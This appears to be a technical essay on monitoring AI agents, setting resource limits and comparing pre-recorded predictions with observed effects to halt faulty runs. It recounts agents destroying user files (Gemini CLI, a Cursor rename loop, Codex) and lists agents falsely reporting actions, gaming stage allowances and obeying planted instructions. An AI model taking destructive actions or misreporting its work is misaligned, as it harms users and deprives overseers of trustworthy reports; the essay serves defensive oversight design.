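The 99.9th percentile is attractive because it raises only one false alarm a day, but in this example it costs twice as much as the best limit. The $50 cap is nearly useless for detection. The calculation assumes that halting the agent at the limit prevents the whole $5,000 in damage. If the damage builds up while the agent works, the limit should be lower. The calculation also assumes that someone can investigate 27 false alarms a day as carefully as one.

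The first curve is easier to measure. Operators usually have to guess the second, because few have seen enough faulty runs to know what those runs cost.

### How much the cost of one task varies

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests from software projects. Across a model's four runs at a task, the highest token count was on average about twice the lowest, and the largest gap was thirtyfold.

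Smékal used only five of those tasks and one model, Kimi K3, but tested 12 descriptions of each task at three levels of thinking effort (how much the model reasons). Each combination was run 15 times, for a total of 2,700 runs. The costs of repeated runs typically had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, so about two-thirds of them were within a factor of 1.34 of the median. This corresponds to a *σ* of 0.29. If costs are lognormal, the twofold gap that Bai and colleagues found among four runs implies a similar *σ*.

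A *σ* of 0.29 would put the 99th percentile of a single task at about twice its median. In the mixed workload above, the 99th percentile was more than six times the median. Much of the variation in an operator's records may therefore come from differences between tasks, and a limit that accounts for the task can be much lower. But a lognormal curve this narrow would almost never produce thirtyfold gaps. Some runs must follow a wider distribution, so a limit based on the curve will cause more false alarms than the formula predicts.

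Smékal also found that the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, regardless of which task description the agent received. An operator should therefore set the limit at a multiple of the task's usual cost rather than a fixed sum above it. A $2 allowance over the average would be far too generous for a ten-cent task and too tight for a $20 one.

High spending seems to be a sign of trouble. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Models also tended to spend more on tasks that none of them could solve, perhaps because they could not reliably recognise a hopeless task. Halting the most expensive runs would save money but lose some correct solutions, since accuracy did not fall sharply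 in those runs.

### Whether agents can forecast their own use

An operator might ask the agent to estimate what a new task will need. Bai and colleagues tested this by letting each agent inspect the code and run commands before estimating. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. All eight models usually underestimated their use. Two older Claude models also used more than twice as many resources on the forecast as on the task, although GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

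A forecast made partway through a task could be better, because the agent has seen how the work is going. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recording complete runs and then replaying them to the same model one turn at a time. After each turn, the model had to either estimate a range for the resources it still needed or report that it could no longer finish within the budget. Replaying the runs kept the resources used for forecasting separate from those used for the work.

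They tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require several searches, coding tasks from SWE-bench, and a simulated business with limits on money, time and warehouse space. Each model produced 64 runs on the coding tasks and 128 in each of the other three environments.

On successful runs, the model's estimated range contained the true remaining use between 0% of the time (Qwen on the search questions) and 50.2% of the time (Gemini in the warehouse). On the coding tasks, this rate ranged from 6.5% for Qwen to 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant. In all 20 pairings of a model with an environment, the model underestimated remaining use more often than it overestimated it. The models that completed the most tasks did not reliably make the best estimates.

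The models also predicted success more than 70% of the time on runs that eventually failed, even after using 60% of the budget. An operator who set limits from these forecasts would halt many runs that were going well, because the estimates were too low, and would get little warning about the runs that were going to fail.

Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run the first time the model declares the task impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This rule is a reasonable addition to an external limit, but it depends on the agent's own judgement.

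Training only partly improved the forecasts. After training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could tell feasible Sokoban puzzles from infeasible ones with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. But the ranges it predicted for remaining resource use contained the true value only 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Models trained on one kind of task and tested on another kept only 17–36% of the score that training had given them.

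In the warehouse task, Lin and colleagues also compared the models' estimates with a simple calculation that divides the amount used so far by the number of turns taken, then multiplies by the turns left. The calculation was often as accurate as the models for money, but the models were usually more accurate for warehouse space. A monitor could do this calculation without consulting the agent. But each warehouse run lasted exactly 12 turns, and nobody knows in advance how many turns a coding task will take.

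Running the task once may be a better guide than asking about it. Smékal used four tasks to learn how cost changes with the description and thinking effort, then predicted the cost of the fifth. Without a trial run, the typical error was 161%. One trial at low effort, costing about 11 cents, cut the error to 36%, and ten trials to 25%. After one trial, the prediction had to be multiplied by 1.9 to cover the average cost in 90% of settings. A limit on individual runs must be higher, because runs vary around that average. The method assumes that a trial is harmless, which is true of a coding task in a sealed container but not of deleting files on a live server.

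### Sharing one limit among several tasks

An operator might avoid forecasting what each task will need by giving the agent a single budget for the whole day's work. The agent then has to decide how much of the budget to give each task. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this, without asking them to forecast anything.

The study used 150 contests built from mathematics, programming and abstract-reasoning problems. Each contest had six problems (three easy, two medium and one hard) and one shared budget, counted in output tokens when the model had no tools and in actions when it did. Because some models use more than others, each model's budget was either 20% or 80% of what it used without a limit.

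Wang and colleagues also ran every problem separately at several budget levels, five times at each. They used the results to calculate the score each model could have reached if it had divided the shared budget in the best way. The models fell short of that score in 71 of 72 comparisons, which covered six models and every combination of subject, budget and access to tools, and matched it in the other. Without tools, the average shortfall was 1.16 correct answers out of six.

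The best possible division can only be identified in hindsight, and choosing it from only a few runs per level probably makes it look somewhat better than it is. An equal division among the six problems is therefore a simpler and more informative comparison. With the 80% budget and no tools, it would have beaten the agent's own choices for at least three of the six models.

Under the 20% budget, when the agent missed a problem that the best division would have funded, it was most often because it had spent the money on other problems. This accounted for 95% of such misses for Hy-3, a model from Tencent. The agent also answered fewer problems correctly later in the list, although the order was random. A shared limit caps total spending, but an early task can use up money that later ones need. The monitor may then halt a sound task because the agent overspent on an earlier one, so each task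 should also have its own limit.

### Limits for a task, a type of task or a stage

For a recurring task, such as a nightly report, the operator can set a limit from that task's own history. This allows the tightest limit, perhaps two or three times the median usage, but the history takes time to collect. After 20 runs, a limit set at the highest usage so far still has up to a 1 in 21 chance, or nearly 5%, of a false alarm on the next run.

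Grouping similar tasks provides more data, as long as the groups differ in resource use. Programming language is one useful way to group them. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) reports that agents can use far more tokens when they write in a language with little training material, partly because they struggle with its syntax. Some agents wrote a prototype in Python first and then translated it. A monitor with a limit based on Python tasks might wrongly flag this as a fault.

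Human estimates of difficulty are less useful. Bai and colleagues compared token use on coding tasks with experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person. The rankings agreed only modestly (Kendall's tau was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship). Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

Limits on each stage of a task can catch a fault sooner than a limit on the whole run. In a case study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that setting up took about 10% of an agent's rounds, exploring the code 30%, fixing it 34%, testing 17% and finishing 10%. In a typical 30-round run, exploration would take about nine rounds. If the operator allows three times the usual amount, a limit on the whole run lets an agent stuck exploring continue for 90 rounds, while a limit on exploration stops it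 after 27.

More limits bring more false alarms. Five stage limits with a false-alarm rate of 1% each can halt up to 5% of normal runs. To keep the total at 1%, the operator can allow 0.2% for each stage, but the distribution-free rule then requires 499 past runs instead of 99. The monitor must also recognise the stages as they happen, whereas Bai and colleagues sorted the rounds afterwards. If the agent declares its own stages, it can get a fresh allowance by announcing the next one.

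It is practical to start with a limit for the type of task and replace it with one for the particular task as runs accumulate. Limits for individual stages are worth adding when the agent does the same kind of work often enough to provide the data needed to set them.

### What makes a fixed level go out of date

All these methods assume that new runs resemble old ones, which can stop being true as soon as the model changes. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. Even with the same model, raising the thinking effort from lowest to highest increased the average cost in Smékal's runs from about $0.12 to $0.56.

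Harder tasks and less detailed instructions have a similar effect. When Smékal reduced a full specification to a short account of what the user wanted, the cost rose by about 30% overall, but by 13% on one task and 115% on another. Teams of agents can also use far more tokens than a single agent. Anthropic estimates that teams in Claude Code use about seven times as many as a standard session when the members plan before acting.

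A percentile used to set a limit can quickly become outdated. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's cost guidance for Claude Code, *Manage costs effectively*, gives an average of $6 per developer per day, with 90% of users below $12. The later version gives an average of $13, with 90% below $30, so a $12 limit based on the earlier guidance would be below the later average. The comparison is rough because the later figures cover only business customers and days on which a developer used the tool.

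Price changes affect only limits set in money. If the provider doubles its prices, the $12.90 limit in the earlier example will halt about 70 normal runs a day instead of 10. If it halves them, a runaway agent can use twice as many tokens before the monitor stops it. It therefore makes sense to use a dollar limit to cap spending and a token or turn limit to detect faults. Turns may be the better measure, because most of the tokens in a long run come from rereading the conversation. In Smékal's runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, and the number of turns tracked cost closely.

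An adaptive baseline handles gradual changes by recalculating the limit from recent runs, such as those of the past 30 days. But it also adapts to gradual faults. Suppose an agent's stored notes keep growing, so each day's runs use 1% more resources than the previous day's. In ten weeks typical resource use doubles, but the limit rises with it, and the monitor halts only about 16 runs a day instead of 10. To catch this, the operator can keep a fixed reference from a period that someone has checked, compare the current median with it, and let the limit rise substantially only after a person has found the reason.

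Changing the limit doesn't help with harmful actions that use almost no resources, such as the single command that deletes every log file. Such low resource use is no more likely in a faulty run than in a normal one, so the probability of a fault stays at 0.1%, below the 0.4% that would justify a halt. Lowering the limit would only stop more normal runs.

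## Recording a prediction and comparing it with what happened

If a single command deletes every log file, a monitor can recognise it only by its effect on the disk. Before an action takes place, the monitor stores a *prediction record*, which states the expected effects and their probabilities. A prediction trigger then compares this record with the observed effects. The difference between the two is the *divergence*.

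### The cycle for a single action

The agent proposes an action and states what it expects to change and how confident it is. The monitor stores this prediction and the exact command where the agent can't alter them, records the current state of the relevant files and services, and then runs the command. Afterwards, the monitor checks the result through its own account on the server, computes the divergence between the prediction and the result, and passes it to the trigger, which either halts the agent or lets it propose its next action.

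Storing the prediction before the agent acts prevents the agent from fitting it to the result, which it could do without being dishonest. In a Hacker News thread reproduced by the site frontpage, one reader described giving a language model an invented history of its own actions and asking why it had taken them. The model gave plausible reasons for things it had never done. This is only an anecdote, but it is a good reason to ask an agent what it expects before it acts.

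The monitor should also run the command itself. Otherwise the agent could record a prediction about one command and then run a different one, perhaps only because it fixed a typo.

Security researchers use a similar cycle to enforce rules about data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes a monitor that suspends each tool call, works out the state the call would produce, and blocks the call if that state breaks a policy. If the monitor allows the call, it then assumes the system is in the predicted state. A prediction trigger also checks the prediction against the system's actual state, which matters when a tool does something its description doesn't cover.

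### A record for the log-file case

Suppose the 12 old logs are in their own folder, /srv/app/oldlogs, and the agent has saved this path in the variable LOGDIR. To delete the logs in that folder, it proposes the command `find "$LOGDIR"/ -name "*.log" -delete`. But the agent's tool starts a fresh session for each command, so the variable is empty when the command runs. The command therefore searches from "/", the top of the disk, and deletes all 1,240 logs on the server.

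| Entry | Stored before the action | Found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Delete the old logs in /srv/app/oldlogs | |
| Action | `find "$LOGDIR"/ -name "*.log" -delete` | Ran as recorded |
| Starting state | 12 logs in the folder, 3 GB in total | |
| Files deleted | Between 10 and 15 (99%) | 1,240 |
| Space freed | Between 2 and 4 GB (95%) | 61 GB |
| Command's result | No error, within 10 seconds (98%) | No error, 2 seconds |
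| Scope | Every file on the disk, running services, scheduled jobs | |
| Exceptions | Temporary files may change; logs in use may grow | |
| Nothing else changes | No other change within the scope (97%) | 1,228 logs missing from other folders |
| Observation | The monitor lists the scope just before the action and five seconds after | Both listings complete |

The command finished quickly and without an error, so an agent that looked only for error messages would have carried on.

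A harmless action can also have effects that differ from those predicted. The four predictions in this record have a 1%, 5%, 2% and 3% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 11%. A trigger that fired whenever any prediction was wrong might halt one harmless action in nine. The measure of divergence therefore has to include how confident each prediction was.

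### Effects that nobody predicted

Suppose the agent had predicted only that between 10 and 15 files would disappear from /srv/app/oldlogs. The command deletes 12 files there and 1,228 elsewhere, so that prediction would come true. Comparing the record with what happened can reveal the other deletions only because the record also includes the clause that nothing else will change.

AI researchers met the same difficulty in the 1960s. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the frame problem. A logical description of an action has to establish everything the action leaves unchanged, and that list never ends. STRIPS, a 1971 planning program, avoided the problem by listing only the facts each action would make true or false, on the assumption that everything else stayed the same. The "nothing else changes" clause makes the same assumption, but the monitor checks whether it holds.

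The clause can be tested only if it names a scope, and the monitor can find only changes within that scope. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes the structure of a database. The change is valid and matches the request, but it silently removes a rule linking two tables that other services depend on. A prediction that covered only the requested change would come true. If the scope includes all the database's rules, comparing them before and after the change shows the missing one at once, possibly hours before any service fails.

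Monitoring only the agent's project folder can be too narrow. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6, working in the coding tool Codex, had unexpectedly deleted files. He said (quoted in Willison, 2026) that this most often happened when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can reach). The model tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home folder, to use a temporary folder instead, and deleted the home folder by mistake. A monitor that watched only a project stored outside the home folder would have missed the deletion.

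The monitor can check for changed files quickly by comparing their names, sizes and modification times, but it will miss a change if a program rewrites a file at the same size and resets its date. Comparing a hash of each file's contents catches such changes but requires reading the whole disk twice, once before the action and once after. Some file systems avoid most of this work because they can take a snapshot quickly and later list what has changed since.

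On a busy server, other programs also change files. An operator can learn which files change by comparing two listings taken while the agent is idle, then exempt those changes from the clause. The exemptions should be narrow. In the record above, for example, logs in use may grow but not disappear. The operating system can also track which program made each change, but if an agent's request causes a database server to delete a file, the deletion may be attributed to the server instead of the agent.

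Some effects leave no difference between the two listings. For example, an agent can read a confidential file and send it to someone, or create a file, use it and delete it. To catch these, the monitor has to record network traffic and file access during the action. Other effects come later. If the agent schedules a nightly clean-up on a second server, the only immediate change is a new entry in that server's list of jobs, which the monitor will miss unless it checks that list.

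### How robots and factories check predictions

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972), by Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson, describes PLANEX, which ran plans on Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS made the plans. For each stage of a plan, PLANEX worked out which facts had to hold for the rest to succeed, meaning those that the remaining actions needed but none of them would bring about in time.

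Suppose the plan is to go to a door, go through it, and push a box in the next room to a window. Before the push, the robot and the box must be in the same room. Before the robot goes through the door, it must be at the door, the door must be open, and the box must be in the next room. After every action, PLANEX checked these sets of facts, starting with the goal and working backwards, and carried out the action for the first set that held. If the robot's wheels slipped in the doorway, the robot tried to go through again. If someone had already moved the box to the window, PLANEX stopped. If someone had closed the door and no set held, PLANEX called STRIPS to make a new plan.

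This is efficient because PLANEX ignores everything that doesn't affect the plan, but ignoring those things is a weakness in a tripwire. If the robot knocks over a lamp on its way to the box, every fact the plan needs still holds, so the robot carries on.

Goal-driven autonomy, a later approach, compares more of the world with the prediction. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha, 2010) describes an agent whose planner predicts the state that will follow each action. If the observed state differs, the agent looks for an explanation of the discrepancy, which may involve something it can't see, and may adopt a new goal in response. For example, if a ship is moving more slowly than predicted, the agent might infer a storm and decide to find shelter. With a halting trigger, the discrepancy would go to a person instead, since the agent's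 new goal could be dangerous.

Dustin Dannenhauer and Héctor Muñoz-Avila (2015) later compared different sets of expectations that such an agent could check. Checking only the last action's effects and the next action's requirements takes little computation, but it misses earlier work that has since been undone. Checking the entire expected state catches this but also flags many irrelevant changes. A compromise is to check the accumulated effects of all actions so far. If an agent copies 12 logs to a backup folder and another program then empties the folder, this check detects the loss before the agent deletes the originals.

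Engineers who monitor machinery work with numbers rather than facts. They run a mathematical model beside the machine, give it the same inputs and subtract its output from the measurement. The result is called the *residual*:

*r* = *y* − *ŷ*,

where *y* is the measured value and *ŷ* the model's value. A healthy machine has a residual close to zero, apart from noise.

Suppose a water tank has a base of 2 square metres. Water enters at 0.10 cubic metres a minute and leaves at 0.06, so the level should rise by 2 cm a minute, or 20 cm in ten minutes. If the gauge shows a rise of only 14 cm, the residual (the measured rise minus the predicted rise) is −6 cm. A leak of 0.012 cubic metres a minute would explain it, but so would a faulty gauge. To find out which it is, engineers add a second residual, for example for the tank's weight. A leak changes both residuals, while a faulty gauge changes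 only the first. A monitor on a server can make the same kind of check with the number of files and the free disk space.

Many of these models also update their estimates from the measurements so that small errors don't build up, but this can hide a slow fault. The leak lowers the tank's level by 0.6 cm a minute, and without correction the residual would keep growing. If the model instead moves its estimate 80% of the way towards each measurement, the residual settles at −0.75 cm, which ordinary gauge noise may conceal.

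If an agent's monitor makes a new starting list of files before every action, each comparison leaves out the errors from earlier actions. If each of 200 actions destroys one more file than predicted, each comparison shows one unexpected loss, and none shows the total of 200. The monitor should therefore also keep the list from the start of the task and compare the current state with that list plus all the predicted changes.

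### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells his account. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a new one. The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename a folder from the inside, and ran a command to create a new folder next to it. According to Gupta, that command failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked.

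Gemini CLI then moved the files. Gupta explained that the Windows move command renames a file when the destination folder doesn't exist. Every file therefore got the same name and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the loss to 21 July and attributes the details to Gupta. According to Slashdot, Google didn't answer a request for comment from the news site Mashable.

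The explanation is in doubt. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command and that AI had helped with the analysis. In the Hacker News thread, one reader objected that Windows stops with an error when someone moves a group of files to a missing folder. Another pointed out that repeated renaming should have left one file with the new folder's name, and that the session's output showed no such file. The agent fairly clearly lost track of the files, but it is not clear how they were destroyed.

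According to Gupta, a prediction record for the first command would have prevented the loss. The record would have contained a single confident prediction, that the new folder would exist afterwards. The monitor would have checked for the folder, found it missing and halted the agent while every file was still in place. PLANEX would have caught the error too, since moving files into a folder requires the folder to exist.

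The agent may have been unable to make this check itself. It wrote in its apology that it wasn't allowed to search outside the project folder, and the new folder was supposed to be outside it. A monitor with its own access would not have had this limitation.

If the folder did exist, that check would have passed, and the loss must have happened during the moves. A suitable prediction to record before a move is that the two folders together will hold the same files afterwards as before. If one command moves everything at once, the monitor would detect the loss only when it was complete. Moving a single file first is safer because, even if Gupta was right about Windows, the first move would only have renamed a file, and the monitor would have detected that the file wasn't in the predicted location.

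A user of the coding tool Cursor reported a similar loss in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent wrote a renaming loop for bash but ran it in zsh, where the part that built the new names produced nothing. The roughly 883 photographs all received the same name, so only one survived. About 250 other files in the folder stayed unchanged, as the user had asked. A prediction that 883 files would become 883 renamed files would have failed, even though the "nothing else changes" clause would have held.

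### Where the predictions come from

The agent is the obvious source of the prediction, since it already has some idea of what its action is for. This helps when the command is wrong. In the log-file case, the agent expected to delete 12 files because it was thinking about the task, so the mistake in its command showed up as a difference from its prediction. But the agent may also be wrong about the task. If it believes that 12 payment records are old logs, it will correctly predict their deletion, and no divergence will appear. It may also have reasons to make its predictions vague.

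A monitor can require an agent to support each prediction with an observation, such as a recent listing that shows 12 files, because agents often act without investigating enough. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of a model and its surrounding software in simulated workplaces. The models were good at assessing an action described to them but did worse when they had to investigate and act for themselves. Many failures came from incomplete investigation or acting too early, and some agents acted even when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence.

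A checker can also test the assumptions behind a command before it runs. *StateMirror* (2026) describes one that looks for mismatches between a coding agent's next call and the state of the project. It allows for files the call is meant to create and errors a test is meant to reveal. In live runs on coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the checker intervened 79 times, and the agent proposed a replacement call in 78 of those cases. In one group of 46 cases, the first replacement removed the mismatch and ran successfully in 45. These results suggest that many false assumptions can be corrected without halting the agent if they are caught before the call runs.

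A separate *world model*, a learned model of how actions change an environment, provides a second prediction. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that predict one step from those that can simulate a whole sequence of actions. Simulating a sequence matters when harm comes indirectly, as with the missing database rule.

Madapathi tested such models in small artificial systems of 10 or 20 linked variables, where the true effect of every action was known. A planning program simulated each possible action for three steps, rejected those that looked unsafe, and took no action if none remained. The best model scored 0.25 in the smaller systems and 0.41 in the larger, on a scale where 0 is the violation rate of a planner with perfect knowledge of the system and 1 is the rate of a planner that expects nothing to change. This model learned which variables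 influence which, but when it had to invent its own variables instead of using the observed ones, it did worse than models without this structure. It therefore seems better to predict things a monitor can count, such as files or database rows. Madapathi did not test language models. He has also withdrawn an earlier claim of a 36-fold safety improvement, because the version of the model behind it had learned no connections between variables.

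A world model can also score well while almost ignoring the action. Most of a scene stays the same from one moment to the next, so a model that predicts little change is usually nearly right. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, examined this in simulated control tasks by keeping the starting point and the observed result fixed and varying the action given to the model. Some nearby actions gave a lower prediction error than the action that had produced the result, even though carrying them out led further from that result. On a server, a model that always predicts "no change" is right about nearly every file. An operator should therefore test a model on actions that changed something, and check that its prediction changes when the command changes.

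Instead of predicting what an action will do, an agent or its monitor can test it in a *dry run*. In the log-file case, the monitor can run the same command with "-print" in place of "-delete", which lists the files without removing them. A database can often carry out a change and then undo it, and an agent can try a program on a copy of the disk. The dry run must use the same settings as the real run. On a copy where LOGDIR still had its value, for example, the command would list only 12 files. An agent usually can't rehearse sending an email or placing an order on a website.

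Before a command runs, the monitor should compare the dry run's forecast with what the agent expected. If the agent expected to delete 12 files and the dry run forecasts 1,240, the monitor halts the agent while all the files still exist. If the monitor instead stored the dry run's figure as the prediction, the real deletion would match it and the trigger would not fire. The same applies to a good world model, which is most useful when its forecast differs from the agent's.

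Records of past actions are the easiest source of predictions for routine work. Suppose 40 earlier clean-ups each removed between 9 and 16 files. Under the distribution-free rule used for resource limits, the chance that the next one falls outside this range is at most 2 in 41, or about 5%. Predicting a range with 99% probability would take 199 past clean-ups. The operator can also bound the rate of an event that has never happened, such as a clean-up changing something outside its folder, with the statistical interval that Solko-Breslin and colleagues use for a tool's failure rate. If the event hasn't occurred in 300 independent trials, its true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

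None of these studies measured how often a language model's predictions about its own commands, web actions or tool calls are correct, which is what an operator would most like to know. Lin and colleagues found that models forecast their own resource use poorly, but the number of files a command will delete may be easier to predict. An operator can find out by recording predictions for a few weeks, without using them to halt the agent, and then counting how many were correct.

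### Why a prediction fails

A divergence can have at least six causes.

| Cause | In the log-file case | How an investigator could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Changed environment | Another program deletes 20 logs at the same moment | The system's records link those deletions to the other program |
| Bad observation | The monitor's second listing stops halfway, so files appear to be missing | A repeat listing gives a different number |
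| Ignorance | The folder held 45 old logs and the agent never looked | The starting list already contradicts the prediction |
| Wrong action | LOGDIR is empty, so the command covers the whole disk | The same command does the same thing on a copy |
| Hostile input | Text planted in a log tells the agent to delete more | The text is in the material the agent had read |
| False report | The agent claims to have deleted 12 files but ran no command | The monitor has no record of the command |

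*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces similar failures through six stages, from collecting data to learning from the result, and separates accidents from attacks at each one. This matters because an attacker can imitate most of the other causes. For example, someone who changes the server's clock makes every file look old, so the agent's mistake looks like ignorance. An investigator who stops at the first plausible explanation may miss the attack.

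The causes also combine. In Gupta's account, a command failed, the agent misread the result, and it then took an action that would have been harmless if the folder had existed. The misreading needs repair, and calling this a wrong action, though accurate, would not identify it.

A false report differs from the other five causes because the monitor is testing the agent's own account of what it did. If the agent claims to have deleted 12 files and the monitor finds all of them still there, the prediction has failed even though nothing on the disk has changed. The agent may have invented the result of a command it never ran. A monitor that relied on the agent's summary would miss the failure, because the summary matches the prediction.

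Repeating the observation is a sensible first test because it takes seconds and can rule out a faulty listing. The monitor's records then show which command ran and whether the starting state was as the agent assumed. Rerunning the command on a copy takes longer. Reading everything the agent had read takes the longest, but it may be the only way to find planted instructions.

The cause also determines what the predictor should learn. Chu and colleagues reserve their highest level for systems that revise their own world model when its predictions fail, and want these systems to validate each revision before using it. If a world model learned from every divergence, it would learn from the log-file case that this clean-up deletes about 1,240 files, and the next such deletion would match the prediction. The operator should let the model learn from a divergence only after someone has traced the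 cause to ignorance or to a lasting change in the environment.

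## Deciding how large a divergence justifies a halt

An agent that expects to delete about 12 files and deletes 1,240 should clearly stop. Most divergences are smaller, such as a command that removes 16 files instead of 15 or takes 12 seconds instead of 10, and the monitor needs a rule for which of these to ignore.

### Surprise

*Surprise* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what the monitor observed. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

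surprise = −log₂ *p*.

An outcome with a probability of 0.5 carries 1 bit of surprise. If a prediction made with 99% confidence fails, the observed outcome had a probability of 0.01 and carries 6.6 bits, about as much as a fair coin landing heads six or seven times in a row. If the prediction holds, the surprise is about 0.01 bits.

If the prediction is "between 10 and 15 files (99%)", deleting 16 files and deleting 1,240 both score 6.6 bits of surprise. To distinguish them, the prediction record has to divide up the remaining 1%. It might give 0.9% to any other number up to 50, 0.099% to 51–500, and 0.001% to anything higher. Deleting 16 files then scores 6.8 bits, and deleting 1,240 scores 16.6.

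An outcome can be highly surprising even when nothing is wrong. If a program picks a file name at random from 1,000 possibilities, whichever name appears has about 10 bits of surprise. The monitor should test a prediction the agent can make confidently, such as "one new file will appear", and ignore the name.

A failed prediction also isn't much evidence of a fault unless the prediction was confident. Suppose one action in 1,000 is faulty, and predictions about faulty actions fail 90% of the time. A prediction made with 99% confidence fails only 1% of the time when nothing is wrong, so its failure is 90 times as likely under a fault and raises the probability of a fault from 0.1% to about 8%. A prediction made with 60% confidence fails 40% of the time when nothing is wrong, so its failure raises that probability to only about 0.2%.

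### Size and reversibility

Surprise does not measure harm, because an odd change to a temporary file can carry as many bits of surprise as the loss of a customer database. The rule for resource limits, to halt when the probability of a fault exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*), accounts for harm through *L*, the loss that a halt would avert. The table applies this rule to the example above, with *C*, the cost of a needless halt, set at $20.

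| Unexpected change | Loss a halt would avert | Halt if the outcome's probability was below |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary files, with a snapshot to restore them | $5 | 0.02% (12 bits) |
| Settings on a live server | $500 | 2% (5.5 bits) |
| Customer records, with no backup | $50,000 | Any failed prediction |

In the last row, the 0.1% chance of a fault before the action is already high enough to justify a halt, so the operator should require approval for such actions in advance.

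*L* covers only future harm, but the size of an unexpected effect is some evidence of how large that harm will be. For example, if an empty variable has just made an agent's command apply to the whole disk, the agent's next command may use the same variable.

An effect that the operator can reverse in a minute may not justify a halt, and the monitor can log it instead. But the agent's next action may make the effect permanent, for instance by emptying the backup folder. The monitor should count an effect as reversible only while the agent cannot alter or delete what the operator needs to reverse it.

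### Two hundred predictions in one run

The longer an agent runs, the more likely the trigger is to fire by accident. Suppose an agent makes 200 independent predictions at 99% confidence, with good *calibration*, meaning that 99% of such predictions hold. The chance that all 200 hold is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A monitor that halted the agent at the first failed prediction would therefore interrupt about 87% of normal runs of this length.

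To keep false alarms to 1% of runs with 200 predictions each, the probability that any given prediction sets off the trigger by mistake can be at most 0.01/200 = 0.00005, which corresponds to a surprisal of 14.3 bits. This limit works even if the predictions are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

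The 1,240 deleted files pass this test easily, with 16.6 bits. But the operator can hardly check a probability that small. Showing with 95% confidence that an event happens less than 0.005% of the time would take about 60,000 trials in which it never happens. A trigger that fires on a single result therefore suits very large divergences, where the exact probability hardly matters. One failed 99% prediction is too common to justify halting a long run, but several close together may justify it.

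### A running score

Adding up raw surprise is a poor way to combine failures, because the total grows in normal runs too. Two hundred calibrated 99% predictions produce about 16 bits of surprise on average when nothing is wrong. The monitor has to compare how likely each result is in a normal run with how likely it is in a faulty one.

Suppose predictions fail 1% of the time normally and 10% of the time under a fault. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, and it halts the agent when the score reaches 100. It multiplies the score by 10 after each failure, because a failure is ten times as likely under a fault. It multiplies the score by 0.909 after each success, because a success is slightly less likely under a fault (0.90/0.99). From a score of 1, two failures in a row are enough to halt the agent. After a single failure, about 24 successes bring the score back to 1.

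The threshold of 100 keeps the chance of a false alarm in a normal run at or below 1%, however long the run lasts. In a normal run, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. Suppose many gamblers each start with $1 and stop if they reach $100. Fair bets keep their average holding at $1, so at most one gambler in 100 can reach $100.

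This is a case of *Ville's inequality*, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to work Jean Ville published in 1939. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives another consequence, that a gambler making fair bets has at most a one-half chance of ever doubling their money. In general, a threshold of 1/*α* limits the chance of a false alarm to *α*, even if the monitor checks the score after every prediction.

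The bound is higher than the real chance, which is about 0.5% in this example because the score usually jumps past 100 rather than landing exactly on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives lower thresholds for an operator who fixes the maximum number of observations beforehand, but the guarantee may fail if monitoring continues beyond that number.

The guarantee holds only if, at every point in a normal run, the chance that the next prediction fails is no more than 1%, given everything that has happened so far. Good calibration on average is not enough. Suppose predictions never fail on nine orderly projects but fail 10% of the time on a tenth, untidy one. The average failure rate is 1%, but the monitor will halt almost every run on the untidy project, and false alarms will affect nearly 10% of all runs instead of 1%.

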